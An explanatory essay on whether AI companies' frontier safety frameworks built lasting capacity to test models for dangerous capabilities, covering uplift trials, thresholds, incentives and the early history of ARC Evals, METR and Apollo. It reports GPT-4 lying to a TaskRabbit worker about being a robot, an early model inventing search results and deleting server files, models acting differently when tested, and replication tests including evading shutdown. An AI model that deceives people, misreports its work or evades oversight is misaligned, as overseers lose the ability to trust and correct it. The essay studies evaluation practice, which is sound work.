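# Did frontier safety frameworks build lasting capacity to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities?

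## What the frameworks are, what the tests are, and what is claimed

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will put in place if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came up with the idea, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Four more joined them later, and twelve frameworks were public by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks mainly cover very large-scale harms, such as those from biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, or automated AI research that advances faster than anyone can manage. They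 began as voluntary promises, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the September 2023 post that introduced the idea, gives the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Its developer would need restrictions reliable enough that no user could get such help, and security strong enough that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers with which anyone could run the model without the restrictions. A developer that could not make the restrictions reliable enough would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If its security was too weak, it would have to protect the weights as well as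 it could and build no more models with such abilities until the security was strong enough.

All of this depends on testing, before any harm happens, whether the model can do X. In the same post, METR warned that the science of such tests was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

### Three frameworks

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version defined levels of capability, matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it plans to do regardless of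 its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI describes a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still being developed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet a Critical threshold, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding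 each step.

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels. Models improve between full assessments, so the alert has to go off before a model reaches a critical level.

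### One evaluation from start to finish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.

Designing a test starts with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI system to the harm. Evaluators identify who the attacker is, what that person lacks, and where a model could fill the gap. For example, the attacker might have an undergraduate science degree, a little money and no specialist training. If a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is what stops such people, even a carefully written test of textbook knowledge measures the wrong thing.

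The next test is a quick set of questions. Biologists write questions about the difficult parts of the path, and the testers score the model's answers, often against those of human experts. The test is easy to repeat on each new version of a model. It works best for ruling danger out, because a model that does badly probably cannot help a novice much. A high score shows that the model has knowledge, but not that a novice could act on it. Eventually models answer nearly all of the questions correctly and the test no longer measures their ability, which testers call saturation.

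Specialists then probe the model at length. They ask follow-up questions, focus on the steps where real projects fail, and judge whether the model's mistakes would stop a novice or could be corrected. This is closer to real use than a fixed list of questions, but the result depends on the judgement of a few people, and other specialists might disagree.

The most direct test is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Testers randomly assign novices to two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary resources, and grade what each produces. METR cites Anthropic's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which included uplift trials, tests of whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions.

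An invented example shows how hard the results are to interpret. Suppose each group has ten people, and the average score is 20% without the model and 40% with it, so performance doubles. If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly 1 point to 39. The result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no help to a near tripling of performance. Larger groups would narrow the range, but the trial would cost more and take weeks longer while the company waits to release its model.

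Each of these steps involves elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts or further training. Without it, a test can show only how the model performed that day. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy updates that some of its tests in the RSP's first year lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities. Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company put into testing for it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

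Someone then has to compare the evidence with the threshold. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold, as quoted by METR, is "meaningful" assistance to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is enough uplift to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. If a trial's control group can use today's freely available chatbots, the trial will measure less uplift than it would against OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

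None of the three companies attaches a number to its threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticized earlier versions of the frameworks for this in *Scaling AI Safely* (2024), arguing that reasonable people would differ over what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance". So people inside the company decide whether the doubling in the invented trial crosses the threshold.

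The last step is deciding on safeguards. Anthropic promises four for models above its novice threshold: filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the weights. Google DeepMind requires a governance body to find the remaining risk acceptable before release. For a model at a critical level, the body also needs a safety case, which is a structured written argument that the deployment is safe enough. The body may consider whether other companies already offer the same ability with weaker protection. A release can therefore go ahead even if a sound test gives an alarming result.

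Developers usually publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic now also issues a risk report every three to six months, in which it makes a case for how much risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), presents its case about misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, in eight claims. The first, which only testing can support, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

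### Who does the testing

Evaluation capacity means the staff, methods, model access, money and standing needed to run such tests and have the results taken seriously. It exists in three kinds of places.

Company teams have the closest access. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the risk assessments, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google DeepMind's staff run what the company calls early warning evaluations. OpenAI gave the job to a Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing ones, but the company denies disbanding it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agree that separate senior people now lead the work on biology and on cybersecurity.

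Independent evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and government that test models or review a developer's claims about risk. METR is best known for measuring the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining what goes on inside a model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that all four would serve as embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

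Some governments run institutes that test frontier models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST.

### The claim, in three questions

The promise to pause was the most striking part of the first framework, and Anthropic has since narrowed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes a plan to revise OpenAI's framework too. Defenders can still make a more modest claim, that even if the frameworks failed in other ways, they gave companies, independent evaluators and governments a reason to develop the staff, methods and access that testing needs. Anthropic counts the RSP's role as a "forcing function", a deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off, among the policy's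 successes. The defenders' claim combines three questions that could have different answers.

The frameworks could have contributed to this capacity to different degrees. A framework might have created a testing team, brought its creation forward by a year, enlarged an existing team, or shifted a team's attention from one danger to another.

Has the capacity lasted? Frameworks change every few months, and a team that a company built to satisfy one version may have no obvious job under the next. "Lasting" is vague enough to let almost anyone claim success, so it helps to break it into five tests:

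- Staff: do the people who know how to run these evaluations still do that work, and could the organisation replace them if they left?
- Methods: do the tests still tell a dangerous model from a safe one, or have they saturated?
- Access: can testers reach the strongest models, including unreleased ones, early enough and with few enough restrictions to test them properly?
- Money: does the funding outlast a single grant, contract or budget year, and could the tester afford to displease whoever pays?
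- Power to affect decisions: can a bad result delay a release, force a safeguard or at least reach the public?

An organisation can pass some of these tests and fail others. OpenAI's reorganisation, for example, may have left its staff largely intact, since by Constantin's account nobody appears to have lost a job. But a list of who works where does not show whether specialists spread across several teams can still stop a release.

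One of the five tests is whether the capacity can scale to systems more capable than the people testing them. A well-funded team with full access could pass most of the other tests and still be unable to say what a superhuman model can do. Much of the biology evaluation depends on experts who can recognise the right answer. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it liked.

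### Why the cause has to be inferred

Whether the frameworks caused lasting evaluation capacity depends on what would have happened without them. In an uplift study, researchers can compare a group that has the model with one that doesn't. The frameworks have no such control group, because no one can observe an AI industry in which Anthropic never published its policy and everything else stayed the same.

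That leaves inference from several kinds of evidence, each weak in some way. Dates can show that a framework did not create testing that already existed. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before the first framework appeared, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Dates are much weaker evidence that a framework caused the testing that followed it. METR both ran early tests and helped Anthropic write its policy, and the same worry about catastrophic risk could have produced both the tests and the policy. People involved in the decisions can say which arguments secured funding, which a timeline can't show, but many of them have a stake in the answer. Policy texts show what a company promised but are poor evidence of what it did, which has to be judged from its conduct, its spending and the access it gave to outsiders.

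Comparisons help a little in judging the frameworks' effect. If testing grew just as fast for dangers that the frameworks left out, or at companies without a framework, the frameworks probably mattered less than their defenders think. Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff.

Legislation also makes the frameworks' effect harder to isolate. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a company keeps its testers because a law requires it to, the frameworks may still have contributed indirectly, unless legislators would have written much the same law without them.

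## Why a framework might create evaluation capacity, and why it might not

The people who proposed frameworks mainly wanted better safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, had three goals. He wanted to put pressure on developers, because a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will be embarrassed if it doesn't have it in time. He wanted companies to test practices that regulators could later require. He also wanted people to agree more about which models were becoming dangerous. None of these goals required unbreakable promises, and Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

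Anthropic describes its original "theory of change" in similar terms. It hoped the RSP would make safeguards a requirement for launching a model and would encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. Each threshold would also give Anthropic an occasion to show governments and competitors the evidence and urge them to act. Anthropic expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company to implement alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

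Neither account lists a bigger testing workforce as a goal, so any evaluation capacity that frameworks created was mostly a by-product. Karnofsky recalls that there was already a lot of interest in testing for dangerous capabilities, and that he hoped frameworks would lead people to tie the tests to specific threats.

### From a threshold to a permanent team

A framework might create evaluation capacity because its thresholds are useless unless someone can measure how close a model is to them. One of METR's examples in 2023 was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. A company that promises to act before its models can do this has to decide what counts as doing it and build a test. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024), Karnofsky argues that a commitment gives test designers a clear target, even for abilities that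 no model has yet. For instance, researchers could let novices chat on Slack with a human expert who stands in for a future model. The transcripts would show where expert help matters most, and the researchers could turn them into quick automated tests.

Testing is also the first thing a company has to pay for. METR thought frameworks would appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who think the worry is premature, because the safeguards apply only if the danger appears. Karnofsky notes that the sceptics might expect a commitment to lead to little beyond running evaluations. But those evaluations have to start right away, even if no model ever reaches the threshold that triggers the safeguards.

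Someone has to run the evaluations. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams, including security and red teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses), "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready in time. This suggests a deadline can make a company hire, although most of those people were presumably building safeguards rather than tests. METR also wanted frameworks to let outsiders verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and Karnofsky thought the frameworks' long-run success would probably depend on qualified external auditors. METR had a stake in this. The original wording of its post, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, expresses excitement about advancing the science of evaluations to help companies carry out such policies.

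Repeated testing is supposed to make evaluation capacity permanent. Developers release new models every few months, so they have to repeat the tests, and companies tend to give a recurring job a budget, a manager and its own software. METR expected companies to work through many practical problems as they gained experience. But a company can also avoid measuring a dangerous capability by assuming the model has it. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had passed a threshold, it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. A company that has done this has less need to know exactly what the model can do, at least until the next threshold.

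Finally, regulators can require what companies already do, and a legal duty would keep a company testing after it lost interest. METR described frameworks as "practice" for later rules, and expected the people who had carried them out to be valuable hires for those writing or enforcing the rules. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of frameworks, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they would build up procedures and experience that many forms of regulation need. In 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable of a year or two of voluntary commitments, followed by formal standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps soon after.

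### A reason not to find the danger

A framework can also discourage a company from looking for dangerous capabilities, because the company may have to act on what it finds as well as disclose it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models a milder version of this problem, in which firms choose how much to learn about the dangers of their products and may have to disclose what they learn. Firms in the model learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about anything unfavourable.

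An invented example shows how a framework could reduce testing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous, and a thorough test costs $2 million. Without a framework, the company can respond to a dangerous result with a modest fix that costs $5 million and saves it $15 million in lawsuits and scandal. Testing is worth 0.3 × (15 − 5) − 2 = $1 million, so the company tests. Now suppose a framework would require full safeguards and a delay, which cost $50 million and save the company $20 million. Testing is then worth 0.3 × (20 − 50) − 2 = −$11 million, so the company is better off not testing. The full safeguards might still be well worth it for everyone else, since most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people outside the company.

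Frameworks require the test as well as the safeguards, so the company in the example will test if skipping it would cost more than $11 million in embarrassment. But a weak test would also avoid the embarrassment, and outsiders may not be able to tell that it was weak. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

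Hiring outside testers does not guarantee rigorous evaluation. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), companies may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and outside testers may do the same if companies prefer to work with lenient ones. Liability can make the problem worse. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that companies could have strong reasons to suppress what they know if those who disclose risks have no legal protection.

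I expect companies to employ testers despite these incentives. But a company might well have a large, skilled team that works harder to rule out danger than to find it, and counting its staff or published tests would not reveal the problem.

### A promise the company can rewrite

Christiano noted in 2023 that Anthropic could change its policy by publishing the new version and getting its board's approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the ninth version in under three years. A company that expects to revise a requirement soon has less reason to hire specialists for it, and specialists have less reason to build careers on it.

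*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies and found that three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to a companion document or a list of recommendations. For example, OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that leaves outside testing to its discretion, and did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. The three-quarters figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it does not show that frameworks got weaker overall. Zhu also used language models for much of the coding, and no second person repeated the coding.

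A company can also leave its framework unchanged but not follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and notes that there are no standardised external audits of the frameworks.

A company can give up its promise to pause and still keep its testing team. METR's 2023 post included an escape clause that let a company keep building more capable models if its competitors were racing ahead, provided it admitted that doing so was no longer safe. METR expected rigorous testing to continue even then.

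### Other forces that could have paid for it

Before any company had a framework, ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) had made powerful AI a public and political concern, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) had proposed testing for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's post, several companies had also promised the White House that they would test whether their models could replicate themselves. Governments had national security reasons to want tests of whether models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and donors worried about AI catastrophes could have funded independent evaluators even without frameworks.

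Companies also had commercial reasons to test their models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists three: good test results help a company's reputation, regulators were starting to ask for them, and the work can improve products. To find out what a model can do on its own, testers often build tools that make it more capable, and anyone developing AI agents can learn from those tools.

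These forces would not all lead to funding for the same tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) identifies market pressure, liability law and regulation as the usual reasons for firms to invest in safety, and warns that customers cannot easily judge how safe an AI system is. A business customer will notice if an agent cannot finish its work, but will probably never find out whether the agent could help a novice grow a pathogen. Commercial pressure is therefore a better explanation for general tests of ability than for expensive biology trials, which national security concerns and philanthropy are more likely to explain.

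There is a precedent in pollution control. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency started 33/50, a voluntary programme in which companies pledged to halve their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Emissions fell, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that participation was not associated with the decline, though other studies did find an effect. One reason to doubt the programme's effect is that companies could count cuts they had made before it began, much as a framework can get credit for a testing team that already existed.

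A later programme in Ohio suggests that attention alone can change behaviour. The state invited 100 of its biggest polluters to set their own targets, and 44 joined. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, compared the change in emissions at the invited plants with the change at similar plants over the same years. Invited plants cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined, although participants made larger cuts in emissions covered by the Clean Air Act. By analogy, an AI company under close public scrutiny might have built a testing team even without a framework.

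### Where the two accounts disagree

The two explanations lead to different expectations about the record.

| Question | If frameworks built the capacity | If other forces built it |
|---|---|---|
| When does testing grow? | Around the time each company adopts a framework, mainly for the dangers it names | From late 2022 or early 2023, at many companies together, whatever the dates of their frameworks |
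| Which companies do more? | Those with early, specific frameworks | Those with the most capable models, the most public attention or the most government business |
| What happens when a company loosens a commitment? | The tests it required shrink, unless habit or law now sustains them | Testing carries on much as before |
| Who pays? | Developers, through their own teams and contracts with outside testers | Donors, governments and product teams |

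Timing is weak evidence of whether frameworks created evaluation capacity, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published theirs within about eight months, while governments were setting up their own institutes. A company could also hire testers to prepare for a framework it had not yet published.

Comparing companies cannot easily show whether a framework leads to more testing, because a company that worries more about risk may both adopt a stricter framework and test more. The Ohio researchers could look for similar plants that had not joined, but few companies build frontier models, and nearly all the leading ones have a framework.

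Funding is also ambiguous evidence of whether frameworks had an effect. A donor might support an evaluator because frameworks have created demand for its work, and a developer might pay for tests that mainly serve its products. Payments from developers would still be better evidence than donations, but they would also make evaluators more dependent on the companies they judge.

The most informative evidence would come from a company that loosens one commitment and leaves the others alone. Suppose a company drops persuasion from its framework but keeps biology, and over the next year its persuasion testers fall from six to two while its biology testers rise from ten to twelve. A general hiring boom or loss of interest in safety could not easily explain the difference, because either should have affected both groups. The order of events would still matter, since a company might drop a danger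 from its framework because it had already stopped testing for it.

If a company dropped its commitment to test for dangerous capabilities and then tested less, that would suggest the commitment had been sustaining the testing. If testing continued, the result would be harder to interpret, because the commitment might never have mattered, or it might have created a team that kept testing without it. Distinguishing these explanations would also require knowing whether testing increased when the company first made the commitment.

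A voluntary programme can have a lasting effect on some practices and not others, as happened with 33/50. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) followed about 12,000 plants until 2013. While the programme ran, participants were more likely to prevent pollution at its source and to recycle or treat their waste. After it ended, only the higher rates of recycling, energy recovery and treatment persisted, and participants shifted towards treatment, the EPA's least preferred method. If testing follows the same pattern, companies might keep their cheap automated tests after a framework loosens but drop the slow trials with human participants.

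Loosening a framework by removing the threat of a pause could instead make companies more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold, if that threat had discouraged them from finding danger. Comparing Anthropic's reports from before and after its February 2026 revision could test this, although California's law complicates the comparison because it took effect only weeks earlier.

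## What existed before the first framework, and what followed

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. By then, an outside team had spent about a year testing models for signs of dangerous autonomy. OpenAI and Anthropic had also brought in specialists to see whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and the British government had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce.

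### The first outside testers

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, started in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The team tested for autonomous replication, meaning that a model could acquire money and computing power, use them to run more copies of itself, and keep people from shutting it down. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk from early 2023, Barnes (2023) said the team started with replication because many of the most likely routes to catastrophe include a stage at which the model spreads, and because a model could probably do that before it could do anything more exotic, such as repeatedly improving itself.

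Models were still far from having dangerous capabilities. Barnes described asking text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models, to make a small improvement to the program that connected it to a server. It split the task into sensible steps and searched the code, but when the search found nothing, it made up a summary of the results. It also tended to delete all the files on the server it was running on.

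Barnes acknowledged that the tests were expensive and relied on personal judgement, and that the team lacked the capacity to cover biological weapons or mass persuasion. Before it changed its name, ARC Evals described its work on its website as experimental and said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. In August 2023, *ARC Evals new report* presented the organisation's first public report as a pilot study.

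Apollo Research (2023) announced its founding in London on 29 May and planned to be an outside auditor for the leading companies. It had a research agenda and some starter funding, but was still designing its tests for deception. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June, so a donor was paying for a second evaluator three months before any company had a framework.

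In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, roughly eighty times Apollo's grant. But ministers also wanted the taskforce to promote the use of AI in Britain, and it had to recruit its technical staff almost from scratch.

### The GPT-4 test

ARC's test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best record of what evaluators could do without frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how ARC connected the model to a simple program that repeatedly carried out the model's proposed action and returned the result. GPT-4 could run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

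The team looked for the hardest steps toward that outcome and tested them separately. In one task GPT-4 had to install an open-source language model on a new server. In others it had to run a phishing attack against a particular person, hide its traces, or hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes described the help the model got. ARC had no good way to connect it to the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking where it asked and describing what was on the page. Sometimes the model suggested several actions and a researcher picked the most promising. Researchers also corrected some of its mistakes, such as made-up facts, to see whether it would then succeed or get stuck on a deeper problem. This was a substitute for fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the task), which OpenAI had not given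 ARC the ability to do.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This shows that GPT-4 could deceive a person as one step of a task, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could have managed the whole task.

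ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. Barnes gave the example of phishing. The models knew the steps of a scam, but would send the email before building the fake website it was supposed to link to.

The finding did not apply directly to the model OpenAI released. ARC had tested several early versions, which were held back partly by how much text they could take in and how well they solved problems. The final version was better at both. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and fine-tune it, before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

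This was a modest baseline for evaluation capacity. A small team did much of the work by hand, on versions that OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI had never said what finding would delay the release, so the result had no agreed consequence. Asked when an evaluator would tell a company not to release a model, Barnes told the interviewer that the team was still thinking about this as it tried to draft standards.

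### Testing inside the companies

ARC's work was part of a larger OpenAI effort to find dangers in GPT-4. The company began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in August 2022, the month the model finished training. Some researched the same weapons questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours. Cybersecurity contractors found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them. One tester linked GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools, used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and had one delivered to their home.

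Little of this was easy to repeat on the next model. OpenAI had automated tests for comparing versions during training, but it built them to measure things like hate speech and advice on self-harm or crime.

Anthropic had gone further towards repeatable tests in biology. According to its *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (July 2023), the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who tried to get dangerous information out of its model. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public version. Anthropic also developed tests with numerical scores. The experts found that frontier models could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. This was serious work, though it averaged about six hours a week.

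Google DeepMind was testing whether models could manipulate people. In a game called Make-me-say, a model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which describes the game, had co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They thanked the participants in a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, so people across the field were already discussing these evaluations before GPT-4 came out. They also wrote that very few existing tests deliberately targeted extreme risks and that outside auditing was under-developed.

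On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models for dangers including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. Anthropic later told the British government in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had supported the red-teaming pledge. The companies did not say what results would be too dangerous or how they would respond to them. Anthropic tried to answer both questions in its framework two months later.

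### From the first framework to Seoul

Over the next eight months, testing gained new teams, two government institutes and many more company promises. Most of these developments had a precursor.

| Date | What happened | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces its Preparedness team | Outside experts had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The US announces an AI safety institute and Britain formally launches its own, around a summit at Bletchley Park, England | Britain had announced its taskforce in April |
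| 4 December 2023 | ARC Evals takes the name METR as it becomes an independent nonprofit | The team had worked inside ARC since 2022 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its framework | OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test for several of the same dangers |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | It was already testing for manipulation in May 2023 |
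| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | Seven companies had made the White House commitments |

The timing makes it doubtful that the frameworks led METR to become independent. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated index of its posts, METR announced its plan to become independent on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic published its policy, so it could not have been responding to demand that arose after publication. However, METR had helped Anthropic write the policy and may have expected more work of that kind.

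OpenAI's first framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion (which it later dropped) and model autonomy. OpenAI's testers had already examined GPT-4 for all four dangers. As the Federation of American Scientists notes, the framework did add a commitment to fine-tune models to bring out dangerous abilities and then test those worst-case versions. ARC had tested GPT-4 without such fine-tuning. But OpenAI had already named fine-tuning as a next step in March, and might have done it without a framework.

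Better evidence for the frameworks comes from a study that OpenAI's Preparedness team published in January 2024. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) reports that two groups in the study planned a biological attack, and the group with access to a language model did slightly better. The study was a clear advance on having a few specialists compare GPT-4 with a search engine, and it came from a team that OpenAI had set up along with its framework.

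In March 2024, two months before Google DeepMind released its framework, Phuong and colleagues at the company published results from broader testing of its Gemini models. *ANCHOR* (2026) recounts that they tested for deception, cyberattack skills and the models' ability to spread themselves, among other things. But the company had already seen two competitors' frameworks and may have been preparing its own.

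The Seoul commitments extended the idea well beyond these three companies. Each signatory promised to assess its models' risks before release, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate, which left them a lot of discretion. Just before the French summit, METR posted a list of published policies that covered eight of the sixteen signatories.

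### What the order of events can settle

The first evaluators most likely started because a small group of people was already worried about AI catastrophes, and donors and companies were willing to help them. Published frameworks can't explain their work, because it began before any framework existed. Public alarm about GPT-4 can't explain ARC Evals either, since the team started before the model came out.

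However, the idea of a framework existed before any company published one. From 2022, ARC Evals wanted to produce measurements that companies could use as the basis for if-then commitments. By early 2023, Barnes hoped to write good standards, get some friendly companies to sign up, and then ask governments to make them compulsory. The prospect of frameworks was therefore part of the reason for building the first tests, which a timeline of published policies doesn't show.

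Evaluators may also have helped to cause the frameworks. In a job advertisement from late 2023, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, ARC Evals claimed credit for the White House pledge on self-replication. It also wrote that several leading companies were building evaluation teams inspired by its work and that Anthropic had credited it for the RSP. A recruiting organisation has reason to exaggerate its influence, but the dates are consistent with its account. If ARC's tests persuaded companies both to hire testers and to write frameworks, evaluation teams and frameworks would appear together even if neither caused the other.

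The growth after September 2023 has a similar problem, because the frameworks and institutes had a common cause. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians, and Britain responded by calling the Bletchley summit. Before the summit, officials asked the leading developers about their policies for "responsible capability scaling", and according to the Federation of American Scientists, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection all published documents on it. Britain announced its institute about a week before the summit and formally launched it there. Frameworks and institutes would have multiplied together in late 2023 even if the frameworks had no effect on the institutes.

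Companies' reasons for testing also overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* cites the company's White House commitments and its Preparedness Framework in the same sentence when it introduces the model's evaluations. OpenAI might have run most of those tests with only one of the two in place.

Demand for Apollo's work in its first year came from several sources. Apollo Research (2024) lists a contract with Britain's institute to build deception tests, work for OpenAI on a product before its release, and advice to a company on one section of its framework. Only the advice was clearly prompted by a framework. Apollo grew from 7 to 15 staff in about eight months, but most of its funders were still philanthropic.

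Any effect of the frameworks should be easiest to see at companies that had never tested for dangerous capabilities before signing the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already started testing and would probably have continued in some form without frameworks. If a company with no such record set up a testing team to meet the February 2025 deadline, its framework would be the obvious explanation, although the government pressure that led it to sign might deserve as much credit.

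## What people involved say would exist without the frameworks

The people involved can say what they remember about why donors funded evaluators and why researchers joined them, which a timeline can't show. Their most direct exchange came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on the forum LessWrong in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed with Karnofsky and with METR's Beth Barnes about how much the frameworks had shaped the evaluation field.

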